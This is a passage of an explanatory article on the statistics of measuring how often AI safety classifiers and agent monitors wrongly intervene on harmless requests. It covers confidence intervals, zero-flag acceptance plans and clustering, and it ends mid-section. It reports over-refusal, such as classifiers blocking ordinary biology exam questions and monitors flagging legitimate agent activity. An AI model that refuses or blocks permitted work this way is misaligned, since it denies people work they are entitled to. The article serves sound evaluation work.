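# How many cases it takes to measure how often a safety classifier wrongly intervenes

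## What is a false-intervention rate, and what exactly is counted?

A safety classifier is a model or rule that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or whole conversations for harm and triggers an intervention when the score passes a threshold. The intervention may be a refusal, a block, a switch to another model, a stopped session or a referral to a human reviewer. The false-intervention rate is the share of harmless cases in which the classifier intervenes. It does not count harmful cases that the classifier misses. The rate is often well under one percent, and measuring a rate that low takes a large sample because several thousand harmless conversations may contain only a handful of wrong interventions.

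Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with such classifiers in front of it. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, when a classifier triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documents a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of AI agents and can intervene differently, by stopping a conversation outright. A flag from this system means that someone should review the agent's actions, but it does not establish that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI notes that the system can flag legitimate activity.

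### The false-intervention rate and two rates often mistaken for it

A case is whatever unit the evaluator counts: a message, a conversation, a session or a user. A flag is the classifier's decision to intervene on a case. The false-intervention rate is then the probability of a flag given that the case is benign:

P(flag | benign) = benign cases that the classifier flags ÷ all benign cases

Most of the literature calls the false-intervention rate the false-positive rate (FPR). When the intervention is a refusal, it is usually called the over-refusal rate, which *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) defines as the share of a set of benign queries that a model refuses. Some papers report the true-negative rate, which is 100% minus the FPR, so a true-negative rate of 98.8% means an FPR of 1.2%.

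The definition of a false intervention depends on what counts as "benign". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the scope that the developer has decided to block, and that scope includes "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad ends. A vaccine researcher who asks a virology question and means no harm may therefore lose access to the stronger model without the flag counting as a false positive. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign, and counts those as false positives. Two evaluators with the same data could report quite different rates if one judged the user's purpose and the other judged the topic.

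Two other rates are easy to confuse with the FPR. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for danger, reports counts that show the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 received 200 sequences to screen, 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign, and declined to engage with many of them. The model itself refused, but the arithmetic is the same for a separate classifier.

| Sequences | Refused | Not refused | Total |
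| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| Toxin stand-ins | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| All | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The false-intervention rate is 37 out of 100, or 37%. The flag rate, the share of all cases that draw a flag, is 94 out of 200, or 47%. The share of flags that are wrong is 37 out of 94, or 39%. (The "FPR" that *BioFirewall* itself gives for this model is yet another number, since it covers only the sequences that the model agreed to screen.)

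The flag rate mixes right and wrong flags in proportions that depend on the traffic. With π for the harmful share of cases and TPR, the true-positive rate, for the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags,

flag rate = (1 − π) · FPR + π · TPR

In the table, π is one half, but real traffic is mostly harmless. If a classifier with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 90% screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, it flags 999 benign conversations and 900 harmful ones. The flag rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the FPR, and 53% of the flags are wrong.

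So we can infer little about the false-intervention rate from a large share of wrong flags. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from monitors of AI agents fell on safe runs. They call this a high false-positive rate, but statisticians call the share of flags that are wrong the false discovery rate. Calculating the false-positive rate would also require the number of safe runs that raised no alarm.

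The flag rate is more useful because it is a weighted average of FPR and TPR, so the FPR lies below it as long as the classifier flags harmful cases more often than benign ones. The size of the gap depends on π. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic and treat it more or less as a false-positive rate. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 90% of those, the FPR would be about 0.041%. If one in 2,000 were harmful and it caught the same share, the FPR would be about 0.005%, a tenth of the flag rate.

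Changes over time have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a cut of about 60% in two ways, as fewer false positives in cybersecurity and as fewer interventions per session. Part of that cut came from a policy change that allows the newer model to search for software vulnerabilities. When a developer allows more uses, interventions can fall without the classifier making fewer mistakes.

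### Choosing the unit

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, the classifiers check every request, and they also review files, search results and whatever else the model reads. A long session gives them many chances to fire. If each benign message has a probability p of drawing a flag, it escapes with probability 1 − p. If the messages are independent, all k messages of a conversation escape with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one flag is

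1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1% and k is 20, the rate per conversation is about 2%. A user who has thirty such conversations in a month has about a 45% chance of experiencing at least one wrong intervention. An evaluator could truthfully report any of these three figures for the same classifier. If every session held twenty independent requests, a rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request.

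Messages in one conversation are not really independent. Anthropic notes that a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback may trigger the same safeguards again while the original request is still in the conversation. When flags cluster like this, the same number of flags falls in fewer conversations. However strong the dependence, if the rate per message is p, the rate per conversation of k messages lies between p and k times p, here between 0.1% and 2%. Finding the actual rate requires counting conversations directly.

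The unit also affects which cases are benign. A conversation with one harmful message and nineteen harmless ones is a harmful conversation, so it is excluded from a per-conversation rate, but its nineteen harmless messages still count in a per-message rate. The evaluator also has to decide which event counts as a flag. In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, a first stage that uses little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more, and only the final decision can lead to a refusal. Counting escalations as interventions would make the rate a hundred times too high.

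On a popular service, even a small false-intervention rate affects many people. A rate of 0.1% over ten million benign conversations means 10,000 wrong interventions. If that measured rate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the true number could be zero or 20,000.

### Sampling error and precision

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and an evaluator draws 5,000 benign conversations at random. The expected number of flags is five, but the sample might contain three or eight. If many evaluators each drew their own 5,000, about 96 in 100 of them would find between one and nine flags, and would report rates from 0.02% to 0.18%. This variation, which comes only from which conversations each evaluator happens to draw, is called sampling error.

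The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates across such repeated samples, or roughly how far a typical estimate is from the true rate. For n independent cases and a true rate p, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 0.045 percentage points, almost half the true rate.

An evaluator normally has one sample and does not know the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from that sample by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. A real one appears in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026). The scam detector wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations, a rate of 2.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 6.7%. The data are thus compatible with a detector that disturbs one harmless conversation in a hundred, and also with one that disturbs one in fifteen. (All four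 false alarms were wrong-number exchanges, a reminder that flags may fall on similar cases together, which the formula above ignores.)

The half-width is the distance from the estimate to one end of the interval. Textbook intervals are symmetric, so they have a single half-width. The scam detector's interval extends 1.7 points below the estimate and 4.0 points above it. This asymmetry is common when there are few flags and the rate is close to zero.

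Precision can be absolute or relative. An interval of 0.1% plus or minus 0.05 percentage points has an absolute half-width of 0.05 points and a relative half-width of 50%, since 0.05 is half of 0.1. Around a rate of 10%, the same 0.05 points would be a relative half-width of only 0.5%. For rare flags, the relative figure is usually more informative. An estimate of 0.1% that is accurate to within one percentage point allows any rate from zero to 1.1%, or up to 110,000 wrong interventions over ten million benign conversations. A relative half-width of 50% narrows that to between 5,000 and 15,000.

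### Traffic samples and borderline test sets

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the sample comes from the wrong population, adding cases narrows the interval around the wrong number.

Many evaluations of safety classifiers use prompts written to provoke mistakes. XSTest, for instance, consists of safe prompts that contain alarming words. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, ran two classifiers on 100 of these prompts and measured false-alarm rates of 16% and 45%. It concludes from the higher figure that a deployed system would flag nearly half of clearly safe patient queries. That doesn't follow, because patients don't write their questions to look dangerous, and the rate on their questions could be far lower. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting over-refusal on XSTest separately from over-refusal on seven ordinary benchmarks.

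The FPR on an ordinary benchmark can also differ from the FPR on a service's traffic, because the two contain different mixes of benign cases. Each rate is a weighted average, the sum over all kinds of benign case of (share of that kind) × (FPR on that kind). *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested one classifier on seven benign sets. The version built on a Llama model flagged nothing in the sets of code and grade-school mathematics, but flagged 5.3% of Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The average over the seven sets, weighted equally, is 1.2%, but a service whose users mostly type general instructions should expect a rate nearer 5%.

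*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous and informal test, shows how much the rate can vary by subject. Claude Fable 5 was given 120 exam questions, fifteen from each of eight subjects, and its safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%). They blocked all fifteen in high-school biology but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test was small and covered one configuration at one time, but the pattern fits Anthropic's account that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The overall rate depends on the choice of subjects and would have been lower with more mathematics questions, so it does not contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions.

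Collections of real conversations come closer, but how researchers filter them matters. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that the non-target half of its main test set contains many direct attacks, so the flag rate on that half is not a false-positive rate on benign traffic. To measure that rate, it used about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot logs, after removing those with known unsafe keywords. The filter keeps out harmful conversations, but it also removes harmless ones that contain the same words, which are probably the harmless conversations a classifier is most likely to flag. One detector in the study flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the ShareGPT conversations, depending on which version of a benchmark was used to set its threshold, so a false-positive rate applies only to a particular threshold and population.

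Borderline sets are still useful because they show how a classifier behaves near its boundary, where random traffic supplies few cases. Sharma and colleagues used both kinds of data in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper. They estimated the increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations and separately examined benign chemistry questions, where the increase was more noticeable. When they set the thresholds, they also allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of additional false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

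## How many cases are needed if every case is independent?

Suppose an evaluator can draw benign cases at random from the right population, and a flag on one case doesn't change the probability of a flag on any other. The number of flags x in n cases then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a heavily biased coin. How large n must be depends on the evaluator's purpose. Showing that the flag rate is below some limit can take far fewer cases than estimating the rate to a chosen precision.

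### Estimating the rate to a chosen precision

In large samples the estimates scatter around the true rate in a roughly normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The half-width d of a 95% interval is therefore z times the standard error,

d = z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

and solving for n gives the textbook sample size, named after the statistician Abraham Wald:

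n = z² · p(1 − p) / d²

To measure a rate of 1% to within 0.5 percentage points, the evaluator multiplies z² (3.8415) by 0.01 × 0.99 and divides by 0.005². The result is 1,521.2, so the evaluator needs 1,522 cases. The table gives the same calculation for lower rates and a tighter interval.

| True rate | Cases for a half-width of 50% of the rate | Cases for a half-width of 20% of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
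| 1% | 1,522 (± 0.5 points) | 9,508 (± 0.2 points) |
| 0.1% | 15,351 (± 0.05 points) | 95,941 (± 0.02 points) |
| 0.05% | 30,717 (± 0.025 points) | 191,977 (± 0.01 points) |
| Expected flags | about 15 | about 96 |

The bottom row is the easiest to remember. If r is the relative half-width, so that d = r · p, the expected number of flags is

n · p = z²(1 − p)/r² ≈ z²/r²

and p has almost dropped out. This happens because a count of rare events has a standard deviation close to its own square root, so the relative error depends only on the count. An evaluator who wants ±50% needs about 15 flags whatever the rate is, and the rate only determines how many cases it takes to collect them. Precision is expensive: ±10% takes about 384 flags, or some 384,000 cases at a rate of 0.1%.

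The formula requires a guess at p, the rate the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose the evaluator guesses 0.1% and collects 15,351 cases. If the true rate is 0.2%, the evaluator will see about 31 flags, and the half-width will be 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.05, though it will fall from 50% of the rate to 35%. If the true rate is 0.02%, the evaluator will see about three flags, and the half-width will be larger than the rate itself, so the evaluator will learn little except that the rate is low.

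Comparing two versions of a classifier takes larger samples, because both rates carry sampling error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through such a comparison for harmful outputs from AI models, and the same arithmetic applies to false flags. An evaluator needs 3,679 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, with a 5% risk of reporting a fall when there is none. The same formula gives about 37,000 cases for each version for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%.

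### Why the textbook interval fails when flags are rare

Once the data are in, the Wald interval uses the observed rate p̂ = x/n in place of the unknown p:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With 1,000 cases and a true rate of 0.1%, the chance that no case is flagged is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the classifier never makes a mistake. About 0.06% of samples contain six or more flags and produce intervals entirely above the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate in 63% of samples, a share statisticians call its coverage.

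The Wald interval is unreliable here because the estimate and its standard error come from the same few flags. A sample that by chance contains too few flags gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Larger samples reduce the problem, but the errors remain lopsided. In the plan with 15,351 cases and a true rate of 0.1%, coverage is about 93%. The interval lies wholly below the true rate in 5.9% of samples and wholly above it in 0.8%, so when it misses, it usually makes the classifier look better than it is.

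Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that coverage doesn't improve steadily as the sample grows. At a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% with 591 cases and then drops to 79.2% with 592. With 591 cases, the interval from a sample with exactly one flag reaches up to 0.5006%, which just includes the true rate. With 592, it reaches only 0.4997%. About 15% of samples contain exactly one flag, and at 592 cases their intervals all miss the true rate.

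Textbooks commonly advise using the Wald interval only with at least five, or at least ten, expected flags. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition without knowing p, and that meeting it is not enough because coverage in large samples can still drop to 87% with a minimum of five expected flags and to 90.5% with a minimum of ten. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (Zhong, Hartman and Zhang, 2026) keeps the Wald formulas for clinical validation studies, but adjusts the risks slightly away from zero and requires five to ten expected events per model parameter. For a single rate of 0.1%, a minimum of ten expected events would require 10,000 cases. That would avoid the zero-width intervals almost entirely, but on Brown and colleagues' figures it would not restore 95% coverage.

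### The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and exact intervals

E. B. Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. Instead of computing one standard error from the data, it tries out every candidate value of p, computes the standard error that this p would imply, and keeps the candidates that lie within z such standard errors of the observed rate. The condition is |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), and solving it as a quadratic equation in p gives

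(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

With no flags this runs from zero to z²/(n + z²), so it keeps a sensible width where the Wald interval collapses.

Agresti and Coull simplified the idea in 1998. Since z²/2 is close to 2, the centre of Wilson's interval is roughly the rate that the evaluator would have observed with two more flagged cases and two more unflagged ones. Their interval applies the Wald formula to these padded data. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (x + z²/2)/ñ, it is

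p̃ ± z · √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of x or more flags is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the probability of x or fewer flags is 2.5%. Software can compute the lower end as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper end as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). When x is zero, the lower end is zero.

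The next table applies the four methods to two samples, and then gives their coverage at a true rate of 0.1%.

| Interval | 15 flags in 15,351 cases | No flags in 1,000 cases | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 15,351 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 0.048% to 0.147% | 0% to 0% | 63% | 93% |
| Wilson | 0.059% to 0.161% | 0% to 0.38% | 92% | 96% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.058% to 0.163% | 0% to 0.46% | 98% | 96% |
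| Exact | 0.055% to 0.161% | 0% to 0.37% | 98% | 96% |

(The Agresti–Coull formula gives a slightly negative lower end for the sample without flags, and the table replaces it with zero.)

The exact interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate. Its coverage is often well above 95%, which makes the interval longer, so Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For samples of up to 40, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics. For larger samples, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval because it is the simplest. In a second paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), the same three statisticians confirmed that the Agresti–Coull interval is on average the longest of the alternatives they compared.

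Their advice covers rates from 0 to 1, but a false-intervention rate is very close to 0, where the intervals rank differently. The Wilson interval's lower end can be too high there. One flag in 1,000 cases gives it a lower end of 0.018%, while the exact interval's is 0.0025%. If the true rate is so low that the evaluator expects only about 0.18 flags, a single flag makes the Wilson interval miss it, and Brown and colleagues calculate that coverage falls to 83.8%. The exact interval is only slightly longer than Wilson's once there are about a dozen flags. With 15 flags, it is about 4% longer, and the two upper ends agree to the third decimal place of a percent. The exact interval is therefore a reasonable default for rare flags, especially when readers will treat the upper end as a guarantee.

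Using the exact interval instead of the Wald formula increases the sample size needed. The Wald plan for 0.1% ± 0.05 points called for 15,351 cases, with about 15 flags expected. If 15 flags turn up, the estimate is 0.098%, and the exact interval extends 0.043 points below it and 0.063 points above. The upper side, which matters to anyone worried about too many interventions, is a quarter wider than planned. To keep it within 0.05 points at an observed rate of 0.1%, the evaluator needs 24 flags (23 is just short of enough), and therefore about 24,000 cases. That is over 50% more than the Wald formula suggests. Even then, the upper side may be wider than 0.05 points, because 24 is only the expected number of flags. If 30 turn up in the 24,000 cases, the estimate rises to 0.125% and the upper half-width to 0.053 points.

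### Showing that the rate lies below a limit

An evaluator often doesn't need to know the rate, only that it lies below some limit p₀. The simplest plan is to collect n benign cases and pass the classifier only if none of them draws a flag. A classifier whose true rate is exactly p₀ gets through with probability (1 − p₀)^n, and a worse classifier gets through less often. To hold that probability to 5%, the evaluator needs

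(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p₀)

This gives 299 cases for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% replaces 0.05 with 0.01 and increases the number for 0.1% to 4,603. The 2,995 cases are about a fifth of what the Wald formula requires to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within half its value, but they provide less information. If none of them produces a wrong intervention, the evaluator can say that the rate is probably below 0.1%, but not whether it is 0.08% or 0.001%.

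Read in the other direction, the same formula turns a clean run of any length into an upper bound. For small p₀, −ln(1 − p₀) is almost equal to p₀, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper bound after n cases without a flag is about

3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in their 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" If none of 1,000 cases is flagged, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, and the unrounded calculation gives 0.299%. The table above has 0.37% for the same data because it uses a two-sided interval, which puts half of the 5% error in the lower tail even though the lower limit is zero when no cases are flagged. With only 2.5% in the upper tail, the rule becomes 3.7/n.

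Medicine needed the rule because surgeons and drug testers often report no adverse events. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors who read a report of zero complications in a sample of more than 30 patients. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) adds that the usual approximate methods cannot produce a confidence interval when no adverse events are observed, and that such studies commonly left the interval out.

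Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI evaluations. Kaur's table of "false-certification" probabilities gives the chance that a model with a true harm rate p produces no harmful output at all in n independent trials. With a flag on a benign case in place of the harmful output, it gives the chance that a classifier with a false-intervention rate p comes through n cases without a flag:

| True rate | 250 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
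| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% |

The first three sizes come from real test sets, and 250 is the number of safe prompts in XSTest. A classifier that wrongly flags one such prompt in a thousand would usually flag none of the 250. If it flags none, the upper bound on its rate of wrong flags is 1.2%. The bound falls to 0.57% with no wrong flags in 520 cases, and to 0.14% with none in 2,100.

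Kaur also calculates how far a clean run, one without a flag, should shift someone's opinion between two specific rates. A clean run of 2,995 cases is about 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now favour the lower one by 4.5 to 1. A tenfold shift takes 4,602 clean cases. A clean run of 2,995 cases excludes 0.1% at the conventional 95% level but is only moderate evidence that the rate is as low as 0.05%.

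### Misreading an upper bound

The rule-of-three bound is an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but it is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The First Positive*, a medical paper, discusses a test with no false positives in 13,000 uses, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the true false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is correct. If it is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct, even if the test never misses a real case. Treating the bound of three in 13,000 as the actual rate would lower that to 1.7%. So even after 13,000 uses without a false positive, we know almost nothing about how likely the next positive is to be correct. The same is true of flags from a safety classifier that looks for very rare misuse.

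Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to this use of cautious bounds in later calculations. They want the analyst to state a prior, a probability distribution that sums up what is known about the rate before the data, then update it with the data and report the whole resulting distribution. They argue against supposedly uninformative priors because such priors conflict with one another. After n cases with no flags, a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, which is also meant to be neutral but puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 1.9/n, so the choice between the two changes the bound by about a third. An informative prior for a safety classifier could come from measurements of its previous version, but readers who think the two versions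 differ would have good reason to reject the result. The zero-flag plan avoids that dispute by using only the new data.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when analysts add the bounds for several risks. Suppose a service runs three classifiers, and each has a clean record on its own separate sample of 3,000 benign cases. The rule bounds each rate at 0.1%, so the bounds add up to 0.3%. But if the three rates added up to 0.3%, the chance of no flag in any of the samples would be about e^(−9), or one in 8,000. The chance of three clean samples depends only on the sum of the rates, so it is better to bound that sum directly. The correct 95% bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

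### The chance that a good classifier passes

The zero-flag plan limits the risk of passing a bad classifier, but it also fails many good ones. With a limit of 0.1% and 2,995 cases, a classifier whose true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, has a 0.9995^2995, or 22%, chance of passing. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A 90% chance requires a true rate of about 0.0035%, less than a twenty-eighth of the limit. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that the classifier exceeds the limit, although the person who ordered the test may well take it as strong evidence.

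Allowing a few flags helps, as long as the sample grows enough to keep the risk of passing a classifier at the limit no higher than 5%. For c allowed flags, the evaluator looks for the smallest n at which the binomial probability of c or fewer flags, at a true rate of p₀, is at most 5%. With a limit of 0.1%:

| Flags allowed | Cases | Chance of passing at a true 0.05% | At a true 0.02% | At a true 0.01% |
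| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

Allowing one flag increases the required sample by 58%, and allowing two slightly more than doubles it. The larger sample is worthwhile for a classifier whose rate of wrong intervention is a fifth or a tenth of the limit. For a classifier at half the limit, allowing one or two flags barely helps. The evaluator then needs about 19,440 cases, with up to twelve flags allowed, for an 80% chance of passing, which is more cases than the Wald plan needs to estimate the rate. The zero-flag plan therefore saves cases only when the classifier's rate is far below the limit.

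The evaluator has to choose the row before looking at the data. Suppose one of the first 2,995 cases is flagged, and the evaluator then extends the run to 4,742 cases and passes the classifier if there is no second flag. Used alone, each rule has a 5% chance of passing a classifier at the limit. Used together, they have a 7.6% chance, because there are two chances to pass. Some plans allow such extensions, but they need stricter thresholds each time the evaluator checks the results.

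*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) gives a worked example with a limit of 1%. Its classifier sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by medical urgency, and the limit applies to how often it rates a critical case as routine. This error is much more serious than a false intervention, but the binomial arithmetic is the same. Bayizere uses the exact two-sided interval, with 2.5% in each tail, and counts the limit as met only when the upper end is below 1%. The classifier must also have at least an 80% chance of passing, a probability called power. The number of allowed errors must be a whole number, so power jumps up and down as n grows. Bayizere therefore requires at least 80% power at the chosen n and at each of the next nine values.

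If the classifier makes no errors, 368 cases are enough to meet the limit. But a classifier with a true error rate of 0.2% would get through 368 cases without an error only 48% of the time. Reaching 80% power at that rate takes 720 cases, which allow two errors. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it takes 2,470 cases, which allow fifteen. These two figures differ only because they assume different true error rates, and nobody knows the true rate before the test. A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many cases, roughly 7,200 at a true rate of 0.02% and 24,700 at 0.05%. These are higher than the 6,294 and 19,440 in the table because Bayizere's two-sided interval puts 2.5% in the upper tail, while the table puts 5% there.

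Bayizere calls these minimums "a floor on a floor" because the calculation treats every test item as independent, but the project's items are not. A generator produced them by adding different openings and closings to a small set of sentences, so a classifier that misjudges one of those sentences is likely to misjudge most of the messages that contain it.

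## Why do grouped cases count for fewer than their number?

If a classifier wrongly flags one of a chemistry teacher's conversations, it will probably flag others from the same teacher, because their subject and wording are similar. An evaluator therefore learns less about the overall rate from the teacher's second conversation than from another user's. Bayizere's generated messages are similarly repetitive. Statisticians use the term "cluster" for a group of cases that a classifier tends to either flag or not flag together. Formulas that assume independent cases overstate the precision of clustered data, sometimes several times over.

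### Where clusters come from

In chat logs, the usual cluster is the user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people abandon a chatbot after it refuses a request, using two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each conversation, WildChat records a hashed IP address, a code that hides the address but stays the same across visits. Kireyev treated all conversations with the same code as one cluster. A cluster only roughly matches a user, since people in an office may share one address and one person may use several. In the largest set, 36,410 conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo came from 4,483 addresses, and 92.9% of the conversations came from an address that appeared more than once.

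LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Kireyev grouped its conversations by prompt, putting together those whose opening messages were nearly identical. This catches a popular prompt pasted by many users, but not the repetition that comes from one user asking about many subjects, which requires grouping by user. Kireyev could try both on WildChat. In a set of GPT-3.5 conversations, the standard error was 6.55 times as large with grouping by user as with no grouping, and about 3.7 times as large with grouping by prompt. In a GPT-4o set, grouping by prompt made the bigger difference. These standard errors are for the effect of a refusal on whether the user continues, not for a flag rate. On LMSYS, grouping by prompt hardly changed the intervals, but without user identifiers nobody can tell how much dependence it missed.

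The turns of a single conversation also form a cluster because they share a context. Kaur applies this to expert testers, counting a hundred probes as one trial when the tester chooses each probe after reading the model's previous answer.

Test sets also contain clusters, because their writers often fill in one template many ways, or paraphrase or translate one prompt. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. Evaluators also sample several answers to the same prompt, because a language model's answers vary at random. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, put 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times, for 6,750 answers per model.

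### Deriving the design effect

Each benign case has the value 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if not, and this value has variance p(1 − p). Suppose the sample has b independent clusters of m cases each, so that n = b · m. The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the values of two cases in the same cluster, so their covariance is ρ · p(1 − p).

When flags are rare, a correlation ρ of 0.1 between cases in a cluster is strong dependence. A flag on one case raises the probability of a flag on another case in its cluster from p to p + ρ(1 − p). If p is 0.1% and ρ is 0.1, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

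The number of flags in one cluster is a sum of m values. The variance of a sum is the sum of the m variances plus the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(flags in one cluster) = m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p)
= m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The b clusters are independent, so their variances add up to b times this amount. The estimated rate p̂ is the total number of flags divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n²:

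Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent cases. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who described it in 1965 for surveys that sample people within neighbourhoods. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would have the same variance:

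n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ten cases per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. With 25 per cluster it is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of n. The earlier plan to measure a rate of 0.1% to within half its value required 15,351 independent cases. It requires 29,167 cases in clusters of ten, or 52,194 in clusters of 25. If an evaluator collects only 15,351, the interval is 38% wider than planned with clusters of ten and 84% wider with clusters of 25. An evaluator who then applies the formula for independent cases will report an interval that is too narrow.

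The design effect rises from 1 when ρ is 0 to m when ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, every case in a cluster has the same outcome, so the effective sample size is the number of clusters. *GYROval* comes close to this because it ran its models at temperature 0, which makes them give nearly the same answer each time. Its 6,750 answers therefore count as about 225 independent ones, and treating them all as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

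Questions that share a source can be almost as repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule. The average ρ across 30 models was 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. Correcting for this widens the interval around a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

### Why more cases from the same users stop helping

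Increasing m while b stays fixed raises the number of cases and the design effect together. Dividing both parts of n_eff = b · m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] by m gives

n_eff = b / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and n_eff approaches b/ρ. Fifty users with ρ = 0.05 can therefore never supply more than 1,000 effective cases:

| Conversations per user | Total conversations from 50 users | Effective sample size |
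| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 500 | 345 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 513 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 840 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 981 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 998 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on how many human ratings it takes to compare AI models, solves this equation for the number of cases in a single cluster. For b clusters of equal size, the same algebra gives the total number of cases required for an effective sample size of n₀:

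n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ/b)

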